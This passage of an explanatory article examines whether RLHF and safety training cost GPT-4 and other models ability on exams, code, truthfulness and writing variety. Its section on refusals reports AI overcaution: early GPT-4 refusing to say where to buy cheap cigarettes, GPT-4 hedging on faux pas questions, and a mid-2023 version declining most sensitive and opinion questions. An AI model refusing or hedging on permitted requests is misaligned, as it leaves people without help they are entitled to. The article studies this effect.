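The MKSAP is also one of 28 comparisons, and with more comparisons, it is more likely that at least one looks striking by luck. If RLHF had no effect on any exam, the chance that at least one section moved by 1.7 standard errors or more would still be better than 90%. For 2.4 standard errors, the chance is roughly one in three. But an analyst who had decided beforehand to look only at the longest exam wouldn't need this correction, and length is a sensible reason to choose an exam. The result is a plausible sign of a small loss in medicine, but it would need support from other medical tests.

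### Losses and gains that cancel

A model can get the same score before and after training while giving different answers. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) explains, in its account of how to measure forgetting, that comparing accuracy before and after training can't show how many correct answers a model lost, because newly correct answers may offset them.

GPT-4's published section scores would be the same whether the RLHF model lost 68 of the base model's 2,604 correct answers or 717, more than a quarter. It must have lost at least 68, because that was the combined net loss in the sections whose scores fell. If it lost 717, it also gained 710 new correct answers.

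Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that this matters because pieces of knowledge aren't interchangeable: remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore count lost and gained answers separately. They also correct for guessing, since a lucky guess that later turns into an unlucky one looks like forgetting. Their method assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. On a test with k options per question, the share of questions that a model with accuracy a gets right by luck is then

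(1 − a) / (k − 1)

GPT-4's overall score of 78% on four-option questions implies that it guessed about 7% of the questions correctly. By Harmon and colleagues' formula, guessing alone would turn about 54 of the 3,338 answers from right to wrong, and about as many from wrong to right. Losing many more than 54 would suggest a real change, though Harmon and colleagues caution that the model may still have the knowledge behind a lost answer, with the test drawing it out less well.

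### Ceilings, floors and memorised questions

Some exams left little room for improvement. The base model answered 59 of 60 AP Biology questions correctly, so the RLHF model could gain at most one. In eight of the 28 sections, the base model scored 90% or more. Scores this close to the maximum hide gains more than losses, which lowers the average change. They can also hide a loss if a model gets worse at difficult biology but can still answer every question on a school exam.

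The AMC 12 has the opposite problem, because the base model scored 20%, the expected score for random guessing on five-option questions. By Harmon and colleagues' formula, the base model had no measurable knowledge of the exam material that RLHF could reduce.

The changes differ between hard and easy sections. The average change was a gain of 4.7 points in the 11 sections where the base model scored below 70%, and a loss of 2.5 points in the other 17. RLHF may have helped GPT-4 with harder questions, for instance by improving its step-by-step explanations. But part of the pattern is probably due to ceilings, since high scores leave little room for gains, and to regression to the mean, since a model that was unlucky on an exam will tend to do better on a second attempt. The 70% cutoff was also chosen after seeing the scores, so the pattern is a hypothesis that needs testing on another set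 of exams.

Memorised questions also shrink differences, because a question that both models remember from pretraining adds nothing to the measured change. OpenAI found 39% of the LSAT questions in the training data. In the extreme case where both models answered all of these from memory, the five-point gain came entirely from the other 61%, where it would be about eight points. However, OpenAI's matching method can flag questions wrongly as well as miss reworded ones, and leaving out the matched questions made little difference to GPT-4's score on most exams. Memorisation is therefore a reason to think that the individual changes are somewhat understated, but it does not show whether the overall effect of RLHF was good or bad.

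### Why the bar exam dispute doesn't settle the matter

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) challenged GPT-4's top-10% rank on the bar exam. GPT-4 ranked at about the 69th percentile against a July group, which included fewer people retaking the exam (Tech Brew, 2024). Against first-time test-takers, it ranked at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on essays, according to the abstract quoted in Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024). VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers behind the original result reject the lower ranking.

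This dispute is about how GPT-4's score compares with people's, and the score itself is the same whichever comparison group is used. OpenAI published no bar exam score for the base model, but if it had, a different comparison group would have moved both models' ranks. Percentiles are also a poor unit for an alignment tax, because a few extra marks can move a model past a large share of people where many have similar scores, but may hardly change its rank at the top of the scale.

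Martínez also found that GPT-4 did significantly better on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions when prompted with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning than when given only the question. The choice of prompt therefore affects the level of the scores, but it would bias the before-and-after comparison only if the examples helped one model more than the other.

### What a firmer test would need

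OpenAI could most easily have improved the comparison by publishing each model's answer to every question. It must have had these answers to calculate the scores. With them, anyone could count how many questions went from right to wrong after RLHF and how many went from wrong to right, run a paired analysis, and see which kinds of question were affected. Outside researchers can't easily recreate the data because OpenAI didn't release the exam sets it used, as *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) points out.

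Repeated runs would also help, because averaging several answers to each question reduces the part of the uncertainty that comes from the model's own variability. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest change the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the same assumptions and GPT-4's 3,338 questions, this minimum would fall from about 3.2 to 1.8 points. Detecting a one-point change from single answers would take around 13,500 questions under Wang's rule, four times as many as OpenAI used.

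These practices have since become standard advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, Britain and Japan. It recommends running several trials per question, using a power analysis to choose the number of questions, keeping full records of inputs and outputs, and reporting standard errors or confidence intervals. For most exams, OpenAI did follow another of the guidance's recommendations by developing its method on different exam papers from the ones it scored.

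Even good error bars can leave out some uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Some variation comes from the wording of the prompt, which repeated runs with a single prompt can't capture, so a firmer test would also try several prompts on both models.

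More exam data would still describe only the one RLHF model that OpenAI tested. Training is also partly random, with the randomness set by a number called the seed. Wang found that on some tests, the scores of models that differed only in their training seed varied by more than question sampling would explain. To learn how RLHF affects exam scores in general, researchers would have to apply it to the same base model several times and compare the results.

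## What changed in GPT-4 outside the exams

Exams are a small part of what people use GPT-4 for. Other observations from 2023 cover truthfulness, code, refusals and writing, and several show much larger changes than the average exam score did. But few compare the base model directly with the RLHF model. Many compare two post-trained versions or involve only one, so they provide limited evidence about the effect of RLHF.

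### Truthfulness

The clearest gain is on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids tempting falsehoods. RLHF accounted for most of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on this test. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4 correctly answered that you can teach an old dog new tricks, despite the proverb. In another, it gave Presley as the surname of a guitarist and singer called Elvis whose father was an actor. The correct answer is Perkins.

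OpenAI tested the base model with and without worked examples. The examples didn't close the gap, so an unfamiliar question format can't fully explain the base model's low score.

RLHF may have raised GPT-4's TruthfulQA score without teaching it new facts. A base model predicts what people write, and people write "you can't teach an old dog new tricks" far more often than they contradict it, so the model could rate the proverb as more likely text even if it had the relevant knowledge. RLHF rewards answers that raters judge to be true, which could raise the score by changing the answer the model gives by default. Giving the base model a prompt that presents the answers as a careful fact-checker's work would help test this explanation, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

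Memorisation is another possible explanation, because OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions had appeared in the RLHF data. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, but both models had been through RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Post-training also made GPT-4's confidence match its accuracy less closely. On a subset of MMLU, the average gap between the two grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

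### Code

OpenAI's published HumanEval score of 67.0% is for the base model, although readers often take it for the score of the GPT-4 they could use. In each of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. It writes the rest and passes if the function gives the right outputs on a set of tests. This format suits a base model because completing a function is a form of text continuation.

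Two other teams tested post-trained versions of GPT-4. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft had access to the model during its development and described their experiments in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). Liu, Xia and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a study of 26 models, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). The prompts for the three scores below contained no worked examples.

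| GPT-4 version | Tested by | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | OpenAI | 67.0% |
| Early version, before release | Bubeck and colleagues | 82% |
| Post-trained model | Liu and colleagues | 88.4% |

The first and last rows differ by 21 points, or about 35 tasks. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of that difference is 4.4 points, so the choice of tasks is very unlikely to explain it. Differences in method might explain part of it. Each team wrote its own prompts. Liu and colleagues always took the most probable next token, while OpenAI doesn't specify how it sampled the base model's programs.

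Confusing the versions can make a training effect look like a product update. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey, contrasts OpenAI's 67% with the 80% that a benchmark website listed five months later, and presumes that GPT-4 had evolved in the meantime. But Bubeck's team had already measured 82% on a pre-release version, so the difference between a base model and a post-trained one explains the figures better.

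Post-training might have improved GPT-4's code because OpenAI trained it to program. The technical report's credits list 17 people under "Code capability" in the section on reinforcement learning and alignment. If their work included extra training on code, some of the gain came from teaching a skill and is weak evidence about whether making a model helpful or safe weakens its abilities.

Post-training can also make a model more likely to find a solution on its first attempt without greatly widening the set of problems it can solve. Liu and colleagues' results for CodeLlama, an open model for programming, and two fine-tuned relatives illustrate this. The table gives *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is correct:

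| Model (34 billion parameters) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 52.0% | 82.4% | 95.0% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 61.6% | 85.2% | 94.5% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.6% | 90.5% | 96.2% |

With one attempt, the fine-tuned models lead CodeLlama by about 10 and 20 points. With 100 attempts, all three are within two points of each other. Scores that close to the maximum compress the differences, but CodeLlama could clearly produce many correct programs that it didn't produce first. The same may have been true of GPT-4's base model. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with only one program per task because of the time and cost, and OpenAI published no results for repeated attempts by the base model.

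HumanEval's tests are rather lenient. They average fewer than ten per task, and Liu and colleagues found errors in 11% of the benchmark's reference solutions. One of these, a function for checking dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. The team corrected the solutions and added about 80 times as many tests. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so roughly 20 of its 145 passing programs had faults that the original tests missed.

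The stricter score can't be compared with the base model's 67.0%, which comes from the easier tests. If the base model's passing programs had failed the new tests at the same rate as the post-trained model's, the base model would have scored about 58%, still 18 points behind. OpenAI's before-and-after exam comparison left out programming, so its 74.0% average probably understates how much post-training improved GPT-4's measured performance.

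### Refusals and excessive caution

In the technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that RLHF can make a model refuse or hedge too much. Its example is the question "Where do I find cheap cigarettes?" An early GPT-4 declined to answer, on the grounds that it should not help people obtain harmful products. A later version warned about the dangers of smoking and then suggested discount tobacconists, duty-free shops and online sellers.

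The refusal in this example came from the earlier version of GPT-4, though people sometimes cite the example as evidence that safety training made the model refuse more. When asked how to make a bomb, the early version gave general steps and the later one refused. So further training reduced one kind of refusal and increased another. OpenAI presents these as single samples and notes that the model's answers vary. Both versions had been through post-training, so these examples don't show how the base model would have responded.

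During RLHF, OpenAI gave a GPT-4 classifier the model's answer, a set of written rules and, usually, the user's request. The classifier sorted the answer into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests 29% more often. It gives no overall rate of over-refusal, though researchers have since measured this in controlled experiments on other models. The cigarette example suggests that the problem was in the model's behaviour, since the early version very likely knew that tobacconists sell cigarettes.

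OpenAI later changed how it trains models to handle such requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach it used for GPT-5. The model learns to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, rather than choosing between full compliance and refusal based on the user's apparent intent. The researchers found that this made answers both safer and more helpful, especially for requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, so safety does not always require a high rate of refusal.

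Research on other models suggests why refusals may change so easily. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, discusses the "shallow alignment hypothesis", which holds that some post-training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge or reasoning. In some model families, researchers have found small components associated with refusal. According to the survey, these results don't establish that post-training affects only style or leaves reasoning unchanged.

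Excessive caution can also lower a model's test scores even when it doesn't refuse to answer. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with people on tests of understanding what others believe and intend. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, but it struggled with faux pas.

In a typical faux pas story, a visitor calls a friend's curtains horrible just after the friend has bought them. The question is whether the visitor knew the curtains were new. People infer that she didn't, since she would hardly have insulted her friend on purpose. GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't give enough information to be certain. But when the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that she knew or that she didn't, it answered correctly. They concluded that GPT-4 could make the inference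 but was too cautious to commit to it.

GPT-4 showed the ability when the question was changed, so the original score understated what it could do. The study didn't include the base model, so it can't show that RLHF caused the caution. But GPT-4's cautious answers resemble InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin, and RLHF may have caused that hedging.

Strachan and colleagues also found that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did better than people on the original faux pas questions, but this result was misleading. Further tests suggested that the model tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story implied. It scored well because that was the right answer to every original question.

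### Did GPT-4 get worse during 2023?

A test with only one correct answer also caused the best-known dispute about GPT-4's abilities. By mid-2023, many users believed that the model had deteriorated. In *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, behnamoh complained that its answers were faster but shallower and its code had more bugs. Others agreed, and some blamed safety training. One participant suggested that people might be noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off.

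One complaint was that GPT-4 had become worse at drawing unicorns. In the Microsoft Research podcast *The Physics of AI with Sébastien Bubeck* (2023), Bubeck recalls asking the early GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for producing pictures from code. He wanted a task the model couldn't have memorised, and he was confident that nobody had put such a drawing online. The result was imperfect but had a unicorn's defining parts. A user in the Hacker News thread wrote that the public model had once managed something similar, but now drew shapes that barely resembled a four-legged animal.

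Over-refusal would be a less likely explanation for a worse drawing of a unicorn than for a worse answer to a medical question, since the drawing request is harmless and the model still attempts it. But the comment describes one person's impression and includes no drawings. Results can vary considerably between attempts, so a fair comparison would need many drawings from each version with the same prompt.

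OpenAI denied making unannounced changes to the models it offered through its API, which lets programmers use GPT-4 in their own software. Willison, in *The API does not just change without us telling you*, quotes OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick as saying that "the models are static there". Willison points out that Kilpatrick didn't mention ChatGPT, which Willison suspected OpenAI updated more often. So OpenAI's statement and the reports from ChatGPT users could both have been accurate.

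In July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, neither of which was the base model. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The result seemed to confirm that GPT-4 had lost much of its mathematical ability in three months.

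The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The correct answer was always yes, so the score measured only how often a model said yes. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" 0%, although neither could tell primes from composites. Both would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each.

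Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the reasoning in the answers and found that, in most cases, the models hadn't really checked for divisors. The models began to describe the procedure and then skipped to a conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argued that mainly the models' default guess had changed.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the test. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%, about the same as random guessing. The objection was right about the original test, but the versions' scores still differed substantially. The researchers found that the June version less often followed requests to reason step by step, which explained part of the difference. That could make it fail at problems it could still solve, so even the corrected result doesn't establish a loss of ability.

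The coding result had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, but the test didn't check whether the programs were correct. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code. These marks help a chat window display the code, but they stop the program from running if someone copies the whole answer into a file. The change would have caused a real problem for developers whose software relied on the old format, even if the code was just as good.

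Zou's Fiddler AI talk, *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, describes eight kinds of task, including opinion surveys, sensitive questions and medical exams. The June version of GPT-4 answered 5% of the sensitive questions, down from 21% in March, and declined to give an opinion on most survey questions. Its accuracy on the medical exam, the one task that resembled OpenAI's exam test, fell by a little over four percentage points, a much smaller change than the one in its default behaviour.

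Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was hard to call GPT-4 better or worse overall. He compared fine-tuning to gene editing, in which a change made for one purpose can have side effects elsewhere. According to the article, OpenAI's efforts to make GPT-4 safer may have weakened its other abilities. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the researchers didn't know what OpenAI had changed between March and June.

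### Less variety in writing

RLHF may also reduce the variety of a model's writing, which an exam score would be unlikely to reveal. In extreme cases, the model keeps returning to a few typical answers, which researchers often call *mode collapse*.

The formula for RLHF given earlier shows why this can happen. Suppose a base model has ten ways to open a story and uses each one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores one of them a single point above the rest. With the penalty strength β at 1, ideal RLHF would produce a model that uses the favoured opening 23% of the time. With β at 0.1, the model would use it more than 99.9% of the time, so almost every story would begin the same way.

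The same change could leave exam results intact or even improve them, because an exam question has one correct answer and a model benefits from choosing it consistently. Many different stories can satisfy the same request, and a user who asks for five usually wants five different ones. A rater who saw any one of the near-identical stories on its own might still like it.

Variety can help with technical problems too, since extra attempts are of little use if they all contain the same mistake. When Liu and colleagues allowed only one attempt at each programming task, most models did best at a low temperature. With 100 attempts, they usually did best at 0.8, the highest temperature tested.

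There is little evidence about GPT-4 because OpenAI gave few outsiders access to the base model. Some of them found its writing more varied and surprising than ChatGPT's, but such accounts usually rest on selected samples, and these users knew which model they were using. Most controlled comparisons have used other models. Gwern's *'AI mode collapse' directory* collects research and commentary on mode collapse, the wider loss of variety in model output.

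*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with help from GPT-3, or with help from InstructGPT, two OpenAI models that predate GPT-4. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written without help, while GPT-3 had no significant effect. The result fits the idea that post-training narrows what a model writes, although it concerns essays people wrote with a model's suggestions, not stories the model wrote itself.

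Newer models also lose variety in post-training, but they may keep more of it than their usual answers show. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the loss to the human raters. People tend to prefer familiar text, so the reward model learns to favour typical answers even among equally good ones. The researchers then changed only the prompt, asking for several jokes or stories with an estimated probability for each, instead of just one. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly, so at least some of the missing variety was still available after post-training.

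## Before-and-after tests of other models

A year before the GPT-4 tests, Ouyang and colleagues scored GPT-3 before and after RLHF and found much larger losses than GPT-4's. Other teams have reported results ranging from steep falls to small gains. These experiments help to explain when a change as small as GPT-4's is likely.

### InstructGPT's losses and the pretraining mix

The table shows the scores of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) on eight language tests before RLHF, after RLHF, and after a modified version of RLHF. All prompts included worked examples.

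| Test | Task | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | Judge whether a conclusion follows from a passage | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST | Label a film review positive or negative | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| WSC | Name the person a pronoun refers to | 79.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| QuAC | Answer a series of questions about a passage | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
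| SQuAD v2 | Find an answer in a passage, or report that there is none | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Answer questions that require reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | Translate a sentence | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| **Average** | | **63.1** | **56.1** | **64.8** |

Ordinary RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores by about 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation. Its average fell by 7, though the averages are only a rough guide because the tests use different scoring scales.

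The remedy was to keep training the model on pretraining text during RLHF. This adds a second term to the RLHF objective given earlier, so that training maximises

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(t)

where t is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data and π(t) is the probability that the model gives it. If RLHF makes the model worse at predicting such text, log π(t) falls and so does the objective. Halving the probability of a passage, for instance, lowers its log by 0.69. The weight γ controls how much this matters. Ouyang and colleagues set it to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every RLHF example, which doubled the training time.

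With this change, the average rose to 1.6 points above GPT-3's, but without RTE it would have been 0.3 points below. The researchers used SQuAD and DROP to choose γ, so scores may have recovered more on those two tests than on others. Translation remained 3 points down. The extra term also modestly reduced the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative, from 75% after ordinary RLHF to 69%. GPT-3's share was 25%.

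The stronger drift penalty described earlier was a poor substitute, even at 100 times its usual strength.

### Large models that kept their scores

A month after the InstructGPT paper, a team at Anthropic reported a much more encouraging result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). The team applied RLHF to models of several sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and compared each one with the plain language model on MMLU, Lambada (word prediction), TriviaQA (trivia), and four tests of common sense and school science.

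RLHF lowered the small models' average scores, a drop the paper describes as "severe" alignment taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher with RLHF than without it when they were given no worked examples, and about the same when they were given some. The comparison with worked examples more closely matches OpenAI's exam test, which also found almost no change.

The Anthropic team got this result without mixing in pretraining text, so InstructGPT's remedy isn't always necessary, at least on tests like these. The team also skipped supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, and instead first trained the model to behave as though a prompt like the one Askell and colleagues had tested were always present.

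Bai and colleagues also applied RLHF to models already given extra training on Python. The models' HumanEval scores rose, even though the RLHF data contained no code. The researchers presume that the models had improved at following instructions in general. The same effect could explain part of the gap between the HumanEval scores of GPT-4's base and post-trained versions.

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow provides some evidence about written answers. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started from Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. With a handwritten prompt that demonstrated good answers, it could already act as an assistant, and it could search the web for evidence. Raters judged whether each answer with evidence was plausible and whether the evidence supported it.

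The prompted base model met both conditions 70% of the time, compared with 57% for a version with supervised fine-tuning and 68% for one with reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from between 174 and 297 answers, so the two-point gap between the base model and the reinforcement learning version could easily be chance. The models also chose when to search, so they provided evidence for different sets of questions. The result tentatively suggests little overall loss in this skill. Raters generally preferred the trained models' answers, so RLHF had changed the model's behaviour.

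Sparrow's training method may have preserved some of Chinchilla's knowledge. To save memory, Glaese and colleagues froze the first 64 of the model's 80 layers and trained only the last 16. They also penalised drift from the original model.

### More reward, more tax

Lin and colleagues tracked OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model with three billion parameters, during RLHF. They trained it with the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai's team had released. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. A reward model selected the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers then trained the language model on those answers.

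The steady losses in translation and reading comprehension mentioned earlier occurred as the reward rose, so training longer to raise the reward may increase the alignment tax.

Lin and colleagues then compared ways to reduce the tax. They tried stopping early, penalising changes to the model's weights (its parameters), restricting training to small additions to the weights, and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. All of these preserved more ability but gave up some reward. Nearly all of them did worse than a much simpler method, which is to average the weights from before and after RLHF:

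θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF, θ₁ for the weights after it, and α for the share taken from the RLHF model. The averaging happens once, after training, and produces a single ordinary model.

This can beat a simple compromise, as in an invented model with one weight, w. RLHF raises w from 2 to 3. The model's general ability is 70 − 8(w − 2)², and its alignment is 70 − 8(w − 3)².

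| α | Weight | General ability | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 69.5 | 65.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.75 | 65.5 | 69.5 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 62.0 | 70.0 |

Averaging the two models' weights gives 68 on both measures, two points higher than averaging their scores. Each score falls only slightly at first as the weights move away from the model that does best on that measure, so the midpoint keeps most of both models' strengths. In a real network with billions of weights, the curves may not be this smooth, and averaging two models with very different weights may produce a poor one.

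Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the features that a model uses to recognise things. In their simplified theory, each feature sometimes fails, and a model that relies on many different features is less likely to go wrong. If two models use n features each and share m of them, the averaged model performs as if it had

2n² / (n + m)

features. With 20 features each and 10 in common, the average is as reliable as a model with about 27. If all 20 are shared, averaging adds nothing. The benefit also disappears if the two models' tasks have nothing in common.

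The theory predicts that averaging should work best in a network's early layers, where different tasks are likely to need similar features, such as the meanings of words. To test this, the researchers divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the early block improved both the reward and the language tests, while the other blocks gave different trade-offs. This supports the theory, though the theory describes a far simpler model than OpenLLaMA.

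They then chose a separate ratio for each block. On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger open model, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's win rate against GPT-4's answers also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and according to the paper, the method doesn't eliminate the tax.

The recommended ratio is also puzzling. Lin and colleagues suggest α = 0.2, which by their formula keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made to the weights. They report no loss of alignment performance, which would be surprising if four-fifths of that change had been undone. Anyone applying the method would do well to test the ratio in both directions.

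Mixing in pretraining text, as InstructGPT's developers had done, led to higher scores than averaging on reading comprehension but lower scores on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that their sample of pretraining text was too small to cover everything the model had learned from 1.2 trillion tokens. InstructGPT showed a similar pattern, with reading comprehension recovering better than translation.

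### Steering updates away from other abilities

Sun and colleagues try to prevent the damage during safety training, rather than repair it afterward as weight averaging does. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), changes the individual training steps. They applied it to models that already followed instructions, so their results cover the safety tax but not the earlier move from base model to assistant.

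At each step, training calculates a *gradient*, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. OGPSA calculates one gradient for safety and others for general abilities, using a small set of examples for each ability. It then removes from the safety gradient the part that would affect those abilities:

s′ = s − Σ (s · uⱼ) uⱼ

In this formula, s is the safety gradient, and the u's are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that represent the general abilities. The dot product s · uⱼ measures how far the safety gradient points along uⱼ.

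For example, a model with two weights might have a safety gradient of (5, 0) and one general-ability direction of (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 3, so the method subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.8, 2.4), from the safety gradient. That leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to the general-ability direction. A small step along it should leave general ability almost unchanged, but would reduce safety errors only 64% as fast as the original step.

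The calculation holds only for small steps and only for the abilities in the examples. Sun and colleagues used two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. Because the directions shift as the model changes, the team recalculated them every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the type of training.

The table below shows results for two open models after supervised safety training followed by preference training. The first row for each model gives the average score on six tests of truthfulness, knowledge, helpfulness and robustness. IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and StrongREJECT measures how well it resists harmful requests.

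| Model and test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: six general tests | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B: six general tests | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B: MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B: IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
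| Llama 3.1-8B: StrongREJECT | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |

On the six general tests, OGPSA reduced the alignment tax from 5.1 to 1.9 points for Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 for Llama. But Qwen's MMLU score fell further than it did with ordinary training, and Llama lost some of its resistance to harmful requests.

These averages are more informative than the paper's headline measure, an "average gain" that rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen. That measure averages percentage changes over ten tests, so a test with very low scores can dominate it. About 7.5 points of the rise come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where Qwen's score went from 0.5% to 3.0%.

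In the researchers' comparison, supervised safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general training data took just over 4 hours. OGPSA therefore reduced the performance tax but added a small development tax.

Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 12 points and Llama's by 24, but neither model lost much more than 2 points on MMLU, the test most like OpenAI's exams. This matters for interpreting GPT-4's exam scores, because a researcher who looked only at MMLU would have missed most of the decline in Qwen and Llama.

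### How a prompt can create or hide a tax

InstructGPT's result on DROP depends on the prompt. The version with pretraining text mixed into its RLHF training scored 12.3 points below GPT-3 when the prompt included no worked examples, but 1.9 points below when it included some. Both comparisons used the same two models, so lost ability can't explain why the gap changed.

The scoring method may explain part of it. DROP compares the words in a model's answer with the words in the expected one. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "It was people aged 25 to 44", the reply is correct but earns only 60% of the marks, because just three of its seven words match. Assistants tend to answer in full sentences, and worked examples show them to give only the answer itself.

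Across all eight tests in the InstructGPT table, the same model averaged 1.2 points below GPT-3 when the prompt had no worked examples and 1.6 points above it when the prompt included them, so whether it showed an alignment tax depended on the prompt.

A prompt can also hide an improvement. On TruthfulQA, the same version of InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by 44 points when the prompt contained only sample questions and answers. When Ouyang and colleagues added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the lead shrank to 7 points. This happened because the measure gives no credit for true but uninformative answers, and InstructGPT gave many more of those with the instruction.

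A similar effect can hide real losses. For example, a base model might have the knowledge to answer 80% of a test's questions but give an answer only 70% of the time, so it scores 56%. After RLHF, it might have the knowledge to answer only 76% but always give an answer, so it scores 76%. Its score rises 20 points even though it has lost knowledge. Worked examples that got the base model to answer every question would reveal the 4-point loss.

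Tests that score fixed wordings can also be unreliable measures of bias after RLHF. Bai and colleagues found that their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as plain models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. RLHF had moved the models away from that style of text, regardless of its effect on their biases, so a bias test that compares the probabilities of such words would mostly measure noise.

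### Why the results differ

Bai and colleagues' results most directly suggest model size as the explanation. They cite earlier findings that larger models forget less when they learn something new. But they also point out that 52-billion-parameter models had produced the answers in their feedback data, which may have made the data better suited to large models than to small ones.

Other experiments don't show the same pattern. Ordinary RLHF lowered the eight-test average by 3.7 points for the smallest InstructGPT model, 5.1 for the middle one and 7.0 for the largest. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, supervised safety training lowered the IFEval scores of Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, respectively. Larger models may lose less under some training methods, but size doesn't reliably reduce the loss.

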